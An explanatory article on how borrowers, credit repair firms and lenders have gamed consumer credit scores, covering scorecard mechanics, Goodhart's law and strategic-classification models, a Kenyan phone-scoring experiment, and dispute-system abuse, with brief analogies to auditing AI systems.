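# How people and lenders gamed consumer credit scores, and what it teaches about auditing AI systems

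## How a credit score is made and who relies on it

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to fall seriously behind on debts. In the United States, it is calculated from records that lenders keep on their customers and share with one another. Lenders use it to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. The best-known score is the FICO score, named after the company that sells it, which was formerly called Fair Isaac. According to FICO (2026), 90 percent of the top US lenders use it.

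A higher score means easier and cheaper credit, so people have tried to raise their scores for as long as lenders have relied on them. Many simply paid their bills on time. Others disputed accurate entries in their records, paid to be added to a stranger's credit card, or bought products sold mainly as a way to raise a score. Lenders adapted too, the scoring companies revised their formulas, and Congress and the regulators wrote rules. This history is relevant to AI because outside bodies audit AI systems, and customers and regulators act on the results. An AI developer who stands to gain from a good result is in something like the position of a loan applicant, and there are decades of evidence on how loan applicants behave.

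### One account, from lender to score

Maria, an invented borrower, opens a credit card with a $5,000 limit. Her bank is a furnisher, meaning a lender or debt collector that reports account data to the credit bureaus, the companies that keep credit records. Three bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) cover the whole country. Each month the bank sends the bureaus the card's limit, its current and highest balance, and whether Maria has paid on time. The entry for this account in her credit record is called a tradeline. No law requires the bank to report anything. Consumers generally have no choice about taking part, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (Cooper, 2023).

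Besides tradelines, the bureau's file includes court records such as bankruptcies, reports from debt collectors, and a log of the lenders who have asked to see it. Each bureau has its own rules for matching incoming data to people, and some furnishers report to one bureau and not another, so the three files on Maria may differ. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the system had more than 30,000 data sources, and each bureau held records on up to 1.5 billion accounts belonging to about 225 million people.

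When Maria applies for a car loan, the lender asks a bureau for her credit score. Her credit file contains no score, so the bureau calculates one by running FICO's formula on the file as it stands at that moment. The lender pays the bureau, and the bureau pays FICO. According to FICO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the company does not collect or store the consumer data behind the scores, except for de-personalized data that it uses in product development. If the lender approves Maria and reports to the bureaus, her payments go into the same file, where anyone with access can later compare them with the score she had when she applied.

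### The scorecard

The formula is a scorecard. The model builder computes a set of characteristics from the file, divides each into bands, and gives every band a number of points. The score is the sum. A typical model has eight to fifteen characteristics, the Board reports. An invented one with four shows the mechanics:

| Characteristic | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Worst late payment in the past two years | none | 260 |
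| | 30 to 89 days | 200 |
| | 90 days or more | 110 |
| Card balances as a share of card limits | below 50% | 210 |
| | 50% to 90% | 160 |
| | above 90% | 110 |
| Age of oldest account | under 3 years | 90 |
| | 3 to 7 years | 120 |
| | 8 years or more | 150 |
| Applications for credit in the past year | none or one | 110 |
| | two to four | 90 |
| | five or more | 60 |

Maria has never paid late (260 points), her oldest account is four years old (120), and she has applied for credit twice this year (90). She owes $4,600 on her $5,000 card, so her utilization, the share of her card limits that she is using, is 92 percent. That earns 110 points, for a total of 580. If the car lender turns down everyone below 620, it will turn her down. Paying $200 off the card would lower her utilization to 88 percent, move her up one band, and raise her score to 630. Paying off another $1,800 would lower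 her utilization to 52 percent but would not raise her score further.

Points in one row can also make up for points missing in another. A borrower who once paid 30 days late but is in the top band of every other row scores 670 and passes. Before credit scoring, loan officers often used separate requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and might reject an applicant who failed just one.

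The points come from the behavior of past borrowers. The model builder draws a large sample of credit files from one date and looks up the same people 18 to 24 months later. In the Federal Reserve Board's own model a person counted as "bad" if any account had gone 90 days or more past due in the meantime, or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off (the lender writing the debt off) or collection. A regression then finds the weights that best separate the bad from the good. The usual form is

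ln(P(good) / P(bad)) = a + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

where a is a constant and each w is the weight of the band into which the person falls on one characteristic. A last step rescales the result to a convenient range, 300 to 850 for most FICO scores, without changing anyone's place in the order.

Before releasing the model, the builder tests it on a hold-out sample, a set of files not used to set the weights, and usually drops characteristics that do not predict there. (A held-out test in AI rests on a similar idea but guards against a different person, the party being tested, by using items that party has not seen.) A common measure of the model's success is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. It is the largest amount, across all possible scores, by which the percentage of bad borrowers at or below a score exceeds the percentage of good borrowers at or below it. Zero means the score does not separate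 the two groups, and 100 means it separates them perfectly.

The FICO score ranks people by their chance of becoming seriously delinquent on any account, typically within the next 18 to 24 months. It contains no direct information about income or savings. It has ranked borrowers well. According to Fair Isaac's figures, which the Board reproduced in 2007, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among borrowers who scored below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those who scored 760 or above.

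### How one number came to matter so much

Department stores and finance companies began to score applicants in the late 1950s, each with a model for its own customers. General-purpose scores became possible only once the credit bureaus had national, computerized files. The *Supplemental Appendix* on credit reporting data by Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2025) dates Fair Isaac's first score from bureau data to 1981 and the first version of what became the FICO score to 1989. By 1991 all three bureaus were using it. In 1995 Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, recommended FICO scores for all new mortgage applications, and its sister company Fannie Mae soon followed. In 2006 the bureaus jointly launched a competing score, VantageScore, which applies a single formula to all three sets of files. Fair Isaac and VantageScore have since issued several versions of their scores,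 but mortgage lenders kept using old ones for a long time. In April 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced the first new score models for mortgages in decades (*Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, 2026).

A shared score let lenders set cut-offs, though there is no universal threshold. FICO gives the example of one lender that keeps its lowest rates for scores above 730 and another that sets its cut-off at 760. Many lenders give their staff rate sheets, some of them grids in which each cell pairs a range of scores with, say, a range of loan sizes relative to the value of the house. Gibbs and colleagues point out that some lenders' cut-offs are sharp enough for economists to measure how a loan affects people by comparing applicants just above and just below them.

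These cut-offs gave people a reason to game the score. Ten extra points can get a loan for a borrower just under a cut-off, but make no difference to one in the middle of a price band. Gaming also became more useful as lenders adopted a common score. In the 1970s, a trick that fooled one store's scoring system worked, at best, at that store, whereas a trick that raises a FICO score helps with most lenders at once. It may also help with landlords and employers, since they consult credit reports too.

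### What is public and what is secret

FICO publishes the five categories of information behind its scores, with approximate weights:

- payment history, 35 percent
- amounts owed, including utilization, 30 percent
- length of credit history, 15 percent
- credit mix (cards, car loans, mortgages and so on), 10 percent
- new credit, 10 percent

These weights are for the population as a whole. The proportions may differ for a person with a short credit history, and FICO says that the importance of any one item depends on everything else in the report. FICO also lists information it leaves out, such as salary, race and place of residence, and publishes a few exact rules. For example, it does not count inquiries from car, mortgage and student lenders in the 30 days before scoring, so that people can shop around for a loan.

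Consumers can see much of their own credit information. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 entitles them to a free report from each bureau every year, and since 2020 the bureaus have offered free reports weekly. These reports do not include a FICO score. The act also made the bureaus provide scores for a reasonable fee, and since the 2010s banks, card companies and websites such as Credit Karma have shown customers "educational" scores, which may not match the one a lender uses. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must send them a notice. The Federal Reserve's *Module 3 Adverse Action Disclosures* sets out this duty for bank examiners. The reasons a refused applicant receives draw on the score factors, or reason codes, that FICO delivers with each score. These list the areas that most affected the score, in order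 of influence.

From this Maria could learn that her card balance was lowering her score, but not that the cutoff was 90 percent or that crossing it was worth 50 points. The scoring companies keep secret the exact characteristics, the cutoffs between bands, the points, and the rules that assign a file to one of several scorecards for different kinds of borrower (the classic FICO model had ten in 2007). She could still find out a good deal by paying down the card and watching her score.

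Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the formula. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Reserve Board to study, among other things, whether scoring treats some groups of people worse than others. Several commenters proposed auditing the commercial models, but the Board judged this infeasible. An independent auditor would have needed the developers' original samples and every weight, and the samples lacked the names and Social Security numbers that would have let the Board establish each person's race or sex. The Board instead built its own model from 312 candidate characteristics and about 200,000 TransUnion files. It kept 19 of the characteristics, spread over three scorecards, and published the points. On the scorecard for people with at most two accounts, having five or more derogatory accounts or public records with over $100 owing lowered the score by 425 points. The model's raw scale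 runs to 1,000, so this cut the predicted chance of good performance by 42.5 percentage points.

### Gaming, improvement and audit

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it exists to measure, which in credit is the likelihood of repayment. Improvement means raising the score by improving that quality, as when a borrower who has fallen two payments behind catches up and then stays current. The clearest example of gaming is piggybacking, in which a person becomes an authorized user of someone else's card in order to gain the account's history. An authorized user is allowed to use the account but isn't liable for its debt. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes companies that sold authorized-user status from 2007 on. Customers paid a fee and never received the card or its number, yet years of another person's punctual payments could appear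 on their records at once.

Often the act alone does not show whether a borrower is improving or gaming the score. Maria's $200 payment is improvement if she has begun to spend less, but gaming if she borrows the money back the week after the car lender checks her score. On the day of the check, her file is the same in both cases. There is a formal theory of how gaming changes what a lender can learn from a score.

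In AI, the nearest counterpart of a credit check is the third-party audit, in which a body other than the developer (or whoever else is under assessment) and its customer does the assessing. Certification is a formal statement, based on an audit, that a system or organization meets a standard. An audit may produce mixed findings, but certification gives a yes or no, like a lender's cut-off score.

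The parts that people and companies play correspond roughly as follows.

| Role | In credit scoring | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audited party | the consumer | the developer or deployer of the system |
| Evidence supplier | furnishers, through the credit bureaus | largely the developer, plus the auditor's own tests |
| Scorer | FICO or VantageScore, whose formula the bureau runs | the auditor or certification body |
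| Relying party | lenders, mortgage investors, landlords | customers, regulators, insurers |

The largest difference is in the second row. Maria can't stop her bank from reporting her late payments, and to change the evidence she would have to corrupt the bank's data or attach herself to someone else's credit record. By contrast, an AI developer often holds the evidence itself.

Credit scoring is worth studying despite that difference because it lets researchers measure things they can seldom measure in AI. Hundreds of millions of people are scored, so even a trick that only one in a thousand uses leaves a large sample. Researchers also have decades of data. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has followed a 5 percent sample of people with credit reports every quarter since 1999, and the University of Chicago has monthly records on a 10 percent sample since July 2000. Most importantly, furnishers'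 reports show within two years whether the borrower has paid, so anyone with the data can check whether a score of 700 still predicts the same likelihood of repayment. The Federal Reserve Board used a sample of 301,536 records to show that higher scores went with lower rates of serious delinquency in every demographic group it examined. Furlan Nunes (2026), in *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file*, reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had released past scores from the new models, which lets lenders compare them with the old one.

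A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid the loan, and a credit file seldom shows why a balance fell or why someone was added to an old account. Researchers have therefore had to use simulations, rule changes, or borrowers' later behavior to infer how much gaming changed scores.

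## What happens to a score when people respond to it

The points in a scorecard come from how people behaved in the past. Once lenders act on the score, borrowers have a reason to behave differently, and the old link between a credit file and repayment may weaken. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives both this version and Goodhart's more cautious one, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

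*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a welfare program in Colombia where manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 percent of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility formula. In credit, Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, has expressed concern that people who work hard on their scores are "mucking with their relationship to the underlying credit risk". *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, by Gamba and Hennessy, takes his remark as a starting point.

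A lender can use a small model, but not Goodhart's law alone, to work out how much accuracy its score will lose when people respond to it, and whether the lender can get that accuracy back.

### A worked example

Suppose each borrower has a true quality x, which the lender wants to know but cannot see. The lender sees a figure in the borrower's file. The borrower can push that figure up by an amount m, so the file shows x + m. The lender's score is α + β(x + m), where β is the weight on the figure and α is a constant, the intercept. A borrower therefore gains β for every unit added to the file, and pays cm²/2 for the manipulation, so that each further unit costs more than the last. The borrower chooses m to make

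βm − cm²/2

as large as possible. At the best choice, the gain from one more unit (β) equals its cost (cm), so m = β/c. People game more when the weight is heavier and when gaming is cheaper for them.

If everyone has the same c, every file overstates quality by β/c, so every score is too high by β²/c. The lender can subtract that amount from the intercept. The score is then as informative as before, though borrowers have wasted some effort.

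Lowering the intercept cannot fully correct for manipulation when c varies between borrowers. Suppose x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the borrowers cannot manipulate their files (1/c = 0), the other half can do so easily (1/c = 2), and the ability to manipulate is unrelated to quality. With a weight of 1, each borrower in the second half adds 2 to their file, so a manipulator of quality 0 has the same file as a borrower of quality 2 who cannot manipulate. If the lender lowers the intercept by 1, the average inflation, it will score the manipulators 1 too high and everyone else 1 too low.

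For any weight β, the manipulators gain 2β² in score. After the lender has taken off the average, β², gaming leaves each score wrong by β² in one direction or the other. The score also passes on only a fraction β of each person's true quality, so it misses (1 − β)x. These two errors are unrelated, so their squares add up:

mean squared error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

A lender that ignored the files and gave everyone the average score would have β = 0 and an error of 1. A naive lender estimates the weight from files that nobody has yet manipulated, finds that they show quality exactly, and sets β = 1. Once people manipulate their files, its error is also 1, the same as if it had ignored the files.

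The naive lender would presumably notice and fit the model again. When people are responding to a weight β, the weight that best fits their files is 1/(1 + β²). If β starts at 1, the next fit gives 0.5. People then game less, their files become more informative, and the next fit gives 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles near 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. The error there is about 0.32. A lender that knew how borrowers respond could do better by choosing the β that minimizes the error after they respond, about 0.59, and not refitting.

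| How the lender sets the weight | Weight β | Mean squared error | Weight that would best fit the resulting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the files | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fits once, on unmanipulated files | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Refits until the weight is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commits in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

In the last row, where β is 0.59, the files would support a weight of 0.74. A lender that switched to that weight would cut its error to 0.26, but borrowers would then respond to the heavier weight, and the error would rise to 0.37.

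### Using the data less than it seems to deserve

Frankel and Kartik prove this result more generally. In their model, people differ in both quality and gaming ability, and the decision-maker uses a linear rule, as above. The best weight to commit to is always lower than any positive weight that refitting could settle on, whether or not good borrowers tend to be good at gaming.

They split the error into two parts. One comes from the limits of the files, which gaming has made less informative, and the other from failing to make the best use of them. At a weight of 0.68, the second part is zero because the lender is making the best use of the files it has. Since that is its minimum, lowering the weight slightly adds almost nothing to it. But even a small reduction discourages gaming, which makes the files more informative. At 0.59, the first part has fallen from 0.32 to 0.26, while the second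 has risen only to 0.03.

Frankel and Kartik suggest giving relatively more weight in credit scores to the length of a person's credit history, and less to utilization, if length is harder to manipulate. It may not be, since piggybacking lets people acquire the history of an old account.

A bank that follows this advice and deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the refitted weight as the likely result in a competitive market and the lower weight as something a government might bring about. A scoring company that sells one formula to most lenders is better placed to commit to the lower weight, but lenders still decide how steeply their interest rates fall as the score rises. The economist Ian Ball has modeled this situation.

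The advice can also be wrong when gaming ability is itself worth knowing about, because a lighter weight hides it. A student who prepares well for an admissions test may also prepare well for college exams, and a borrower organized enough to time card payments around a loan application is perhaps organized enough to repay the loan. Frankel and Kartik find that a decision-maker who cares enough about gaming ability should put more weight on the data than refitting would.

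### Models of default

Gamba and Hennessy study the same problem in the kind of model that lenders use, where the lender converts the score into a probability of repayment and uses that to set an interest rate. This changes who games the score, because the rate falls quickly as a very low score improves but slowly as a good one does. Weaker borrowers therefore gain more from each extra point and, at the same cost, manipulate more.

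If a lender fits a model to clean data, applies it to borrowers who know about it, and then refits it, the estimates stay the same when the manipulated measure never predicted repayment. When the measure did predict repayment, the intercept, the slope, or both must fall. In simulations where every borrower has the same quadratic cost of manipulation, the intercept falls but the slope rises, because weak borrowers inflate their files more than strong ones and the gap between them narrows. Committing in advance gains the lender almost nothing in these simulations, and with a linear model, manipulation raises the mean squared error by less than 0.0001. However, the simulated borrowers change their files only modestly compared with how much they differ in quality, and a trick that changed files more would do more harm.

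Their most surprising case involves a trick that adds the same amount to anyone's file. Borrowers choose whether to use it, at a private cost that varies from person to person. If the trick is worth using even for the borrower with the highest cost and the least to gain, everyone uses it. All the files rise by the same amount, the lender lowers the intercept to match, and the model predicts as well as it would have without gaming. A lender that can commit to a model in advance may therefore try to make borrowers behave alike. It can raise the weight on the measure above what it would be without gaming, so that the last holdouts use the trick too. If the measure is only a weak predictor, the lender does better by lowering the weight so that hardly anyone uses the trick.

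In Maria's case, if every applicant gained 50 points by paying down a card the week before applying, the car lender could move its cut-off from 620 to 670 and lose nothing. But a borrower without $200 to spare would fall 50 points behind everyone else for a reason unrelated to how they would pay over the next two years. In the worked example above, half the borrowers cannot manipulate their scores at all, so no choice of weight would lead everyone to manipulate. Real tricks also tend to be easier for some people than for others. For example, some people have a parent with an old card, while others must pay a stranger for access to one.

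### Cut-offs, and rules that reward improvement

Computer scientists study gaming mostly as a problem of yes-or-no decisions, under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant learns the rule and may alter the data, at some penalty, before Jury applies it. Jury aims to make decisions that are correct for the original data.

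Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest score is 620 or more, ten extra points cost $100, and the loan is worth $500 to each applicant. Everyone with an honest score between 570 and 620 will then buy enough points to reach 620. The lender can respond by raising the cut-off to 670, which is worth reaching only for people with honest scores of at least 620. Its decisions are then as accurate as they would be without gaming, but good borrowers with honest scores between 620 and 670 must pay up to $500 to get a loan they deserved anyway. If some of them could not buy points, the higher cut-off would shut them out and make the lender's decisions less accurate.

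Finding the best rule is harder when there are many measures and the costs are complicated. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the smallest possible error for one natural family of cost functions. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a paper on predictions that change what they predict, shows that even a rule that no small change would improve probably can't be found efficiently in the worst case.

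In all these models the borrower's true quality stays the same, so every response is gaming. A lender would like a rule that prompts people to become better risks. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan let people divide their effort among several activities and work out when a rule can steer them toward the useful ones. They find that whenever any reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear one can too, so a lender would not need a formula more complicated than a scorecard. In some cases, though, no formula works. Suppose a borrower can lower a card balance either by spending less or by moving the debt to a lender that does not report to the bureaus, and moving the debt is easier. Rewarding low balances then rewards moving the debt, and giving more points for them would only make that more attractive. The lender would need different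 evidence, such as reports from the other lender.

Miller, Milli and Hardt describe the general difficulty in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). A rule rewards improvement only if the behavior it rewards causes the outcome. Paying down debt may make a person more likely to repay the next loan, but having an old account probably does not, even if it predicts repayment well. The usual scoring data cannot settle which factors cause repayment, because a regression finds what correlates with repayment but does not show what would happen if people changed those factors.

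### An experiment with 1,557 phones

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested these ideas on people in Kenya, where lenders score applicants by how they use their phones and gaming has become a problem. One fraudster there used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals and took $30,000 in a day. The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts and battery charging.

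The researchers could not legally make loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead. In some weeks the payment did not depend on behavior, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks it depended on one randomly chosen behavior. For example, the app might pay 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behavior was to change. One extra cent per text sent led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while one extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call an average of half a person more. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

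In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use marked them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviors. One was an ordinary regression, fitted to the weeks without incentives. The other, a robust rule, used the measured costs to predict how people would respond and set its weights accordingly, as the committed lender does in the worked example. For income, the ordinary rule took off 0.4 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The robust rule cut the penalty for sent texts to 0.1 cents and replaced received texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting, while others saw the exact formula and had a calculator for working out their earnings.

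The table gives the typical difference in dollars (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the traits it predicted.

| Rule | On behavior without incentives | In use, formula secret | In use, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust to gaming | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. The robust rule did better than the ordinary rule by 51 cents when the formula was disclosed (p = 0.021), and about equally well when it was secret. It did slightly worse on behavior without incentives, as one would expect from Frankel and Kartik's argument.

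The result is encouraging, but the score in this experiment was weak. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, and for income alone the robust rule's advantage could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495). The researchers' model predicted the disclosed robust rule's error closely, at $4.02, but it predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, when the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the ordinary rule much less effectively than the model predicted.

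Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the common practice of refitting a model whenever its predictions go wrong. In one simulation with three behaviors, the model was still switching between two bad rules after a thousand rounds, though each rule seemed to predict well on the data used to fit it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the refitted model came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

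### Where the assumptions fail

The robust rule needed a measure of the cost of gaming, which no credit scoring company is likely to have. The researchers in Nairobi got theirs by paying people to game, but a company could hardly pay a random sample of Americans to open store cards or join strangers' accounts. Asking people to predict the response is cheaper but less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the incentives, and the costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

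Most of the models also assume that people know the formula, but American borrowers know only the outline of FICO's. In a study in Kenya, participants who did not know the formula changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded less than half the time, so partial knowledge may do less damage than the models predict. The damage may also be uneven if some people learn more about the formula than others.

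The worked example gives every borrower the same reward for each extra point, but real rewards are concentrated at the edges of score bands and at lenders' cut-offs, as with Maria's card. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, the chance of repayment depends only on the borrower's quality. In practice, a higher score brings a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay, so the lower rate could make a gamed score slightly more accurate. If gaming gets a borrower too large a loan, the score could become less accurate.

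Finally, each borrower in these models works alone, and the cost of raising a score stays the same. Real borrowers can hire a firm to do the work, and a firm that finds a cheap method offers it to all its customers at once.

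## Credit repair and the dispute system

A credit repair organization charges consumers for improving their credit records, usually by disputing entries. It cannot change a customer's past payments, so it tries to change what the bureaus' files show. Under federal law, consumers may dispute entries in their own files, and a bureau must remove any disputed entry that nobody confirms in time. This rule protects people with false entries, but it can also lead bureaus to remove true ones.

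For a borrower with a bad record, few tricks raise a score as much as getting a late payment removed from the file. On the invented scorecard above, removing a borrower's only late payment, 90 days overdue, adds 150 points, three times what Maria gained by paying $200 off her card.

### A dispute, step by step

Suppose a debt collector reports that Maria owes $900 on an old phone bill, which she remembers paying. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended several times, lets her dispute the entry with the bureau, with the furnisher (here the collector), or with both. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus, advises people to contact both in its guide *How do I dispute an error on my credit report*. A dispute with the bureau goes like this:

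1. Maria tells the bureau which entry is wrong and why. She can do this online, by phone or by mail, free of charge, and can enclose a receipt.
2. The bureau has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends more information in the meantime. It can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but must tell her so.
3. Within five business days the bureau passes the dispute to the collector through e-OSCAR, an online system that the bureaus share. The message reduces Maria's explanation to a short code, such as the one for "not his/hers", sometimes with a line of text. Since 2013 the bureaus have also been able to attach her documents.
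4. The collector checks its own records and replies that the entry is correct, needs a change, or should go.
5. If the collector confirms the entry, it usually stays. If the entry proves wrong, or if the bureau cannot verify it (perhaps because the collector never replied), the bureau must correct or delete it.

Maria does not have to prove the entry false. The burden is on the other side because a person can hardly prove that they never opened an account, and a company that claims a debt ought to have a record of it. If she loses, she can dispute the entry again with new evidence, add a short statement to her file, complain to the CFPB, or sue.

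### Why true entries disappear, and why many return

A furnisher may fail to confirm an entry for reasons unrelated to whether the debt was real. A collector that bought an old debt may have little record of it beyond a line in a spreadsheet. A small lender may decide that replying costs more than the entry is worth, and some furnishers have gone out of business.

This makes repeated disputes worthwhile even when every entry is true. If a furnisher fails to reply one time in ten, a single dispute has a 10 percent chance of removing an entry, and six disputes in six months have a 47 percent chance of removing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁶). A bureau may reject repeats as frivolous, so the letters need to look different.

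A large volume of letters also leaves less time for each one. According to ProPublica (2026), TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million entries in 2021. If those workers had done nothing else for 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds per entry, which is not long enough to read a bank statement. However, software passes many disputes straight to the furnisher, and TransUnion has since added staff.

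Deleting an entry from a bureau's file doesn't change the furnisher's records, so the account is likely to reappear in the next monthly batch. The bureau may restore the entry if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, but must then notify the consumer within five business days. A lender that missed the deadline because it was busy can certify the entry later. A collector may also sell the debt to another collector, which then reports it under its own name. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), consumers complained increasingly in 2025 about unfamiliar collections "appearing (or reappearing)" on their reports. Presumably some of these were false entries that had come back and others were true ones.

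Even a temporary deletion can help a borrower, because a lender checks the score on one day. A borrower who gets a mortgage that day keeps the interest rate even if the old debt returns to the file a month later.

### From credit clinics to chatbots

In the 1980s, firms that called themselves credit clinics advertised that they could remove late payments and even bankruptcies from a credit record, often for several hundred dollars in advance. Many simply disputed every negative entry, true or false, and kept sending letters. The law then gave bureaus a "reasonable period" to investigate. In 1996, Congress set the 30-day deadline and passed the Credit Repair Organizations Act to regulate the clinics.

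Software later made the business cheap to enter. A program could import a client's three credit reports, pick out the negative entries and fill in template letters, so one person could run a clinic from home and charge a monthly fee. Social media influencers also teach their followers to dispute entries themselves. The CFPB now names these influencers as one cause of the growth in complaints, along with credit repair firms, new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise scores, and AI tools that may act as a person's agent.

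A bureau can spot a clinic's letters when they come from one template, because they resemble one another. A chatbot could make them harder to spot by wording each one differently, even for a firm with thousands of clients. Chatbots could also bring honest people under suspicion if many of them ask for the same kind of letter and receive similar text. There is little evidence on how often either happens. The CFPB wrote in its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) that language models and AI agents "further complicate this area" but did not estimate how many complaints they write.

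### Credit washing

Identity theft victims have a faster remedy. If a thief has opened accounts in their name, they can send the bureau proof of identity, an official identity theft report, and a statement that the debts are not theirs. The bureau must then block the entries within four business days, without waiting for the furnisher to answer. It can refuse or lift the block if it finds that the consumer misrepresented the facts or received the money.

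In credit washing, a borrower, or a firm acting for the borrower, abuses this right by blaming a thief for debts the borrower ran up. While the block lasts, lenders see a cleaner file and may lend more. Filing a false report is a crime, but proving it means showing who opened an account, sometimes years earlier.

It is hard to tell how common this is. The CFPB found that in many 2025 complaints about wrong information, consumers blamed identity theft or fraud and cited or attached police reports or federal identity theft reports. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints that year because they suspected the consumer of fraud, roughly 8 percent of those the agency sent them. But one nationwide bureau made more than 90 percent of these returns. The three bureaus keep files on the same people, and a consumer can complain to all of them at once, so fraudulent complaints ought to reach all three.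 The figure therefore probably reflects one company's policy more than the number of false claims.

This suspicion harms real victims of identity theft, because their paperwork looks the same as a credit washer's. In *Promoting Access to Credit for Everyday Americans*, testimony to Congress for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, Chi Chi Wu (2026) listed the failure of bureaus and creditors to believe some victims among the long-standing problems of credit reporting.

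### How often the files are wrong

The case for making disputes easy depends on how many credit files contain errors. The best-known evidence is a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported to Congress in December 2012. Researchers reviewed 2,968 credit reports with 1,001 consumers and encouraged them to dispute possible errors that could affect their scores. FICO then recalculated the scores.

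Twenty-six percent of participants found at least one such possible error, and 21 percent got a bureau to change at least one report. Scores changed for 13 percent. About 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which would probably have earned them a lower interest rate on a car loan. Extending these results to the whole population, Wu estimates that more than 40 million people have errors and that more than 10 million have errors that would keep them from getting credit or a better rate.

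The FTC study treated an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the report after a dispute, but bureaus must also delete entries they fail to verify. Some of the 21 percent may therefore have had accurate entries deleted, though probably not many, because the participants had less reason to lie than a credit repair clinic's customers. The study could also miss errors that a bureau wrongly refused to correct. In 2015 the FTC reported that 84 of 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded still believed that at least some of the information was wrong.

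Wu argues that the bureaus defer to whatever the furnisher tells them, "like a judge who always rules for the defendant". ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose score fell about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She sent the bureaus documents, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. When she tried again by certified mail, TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request had come from her.

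The CFPB's data give this criticism some support. Bureaus must tell the agency whether their first investigation of a dispute revealed an error by the furnisher, and only Equifax reported any such errors in the period the agency examined. The other two bureaus deal with many of the same furnishers, so it is hard to believe they had none. The agency also found bureaus sending identical or nearly identical replies to more than a thousand consumers each. That is weaker evidence, since a form reply may be appropriate when a credit repair clinic sends form letters.

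### The flood of complaints

A consumer who can't get an error corrected can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and expects a response within 60 days. The agency used to publish how companies responded and, if the consumer agreed, the consumer's account of the problem. Credit repair firms found that this route worked too, and the number of complaints grew enormously. The table combines counts from the CFPB and Wu's testimony.

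| Year | All complaints to the CFPB | About credit or consumer reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | more than 150,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 2.7 million |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 5.8 million |

Credit reporting complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to a peak of more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The number of people complaining is smaller, because someone with a false entry may complain about the furnisher and all three bureaus in one session, which counts as four complaints. The agency also reports that more people are complaining, they file more complaints per session, and more of them return to file again.

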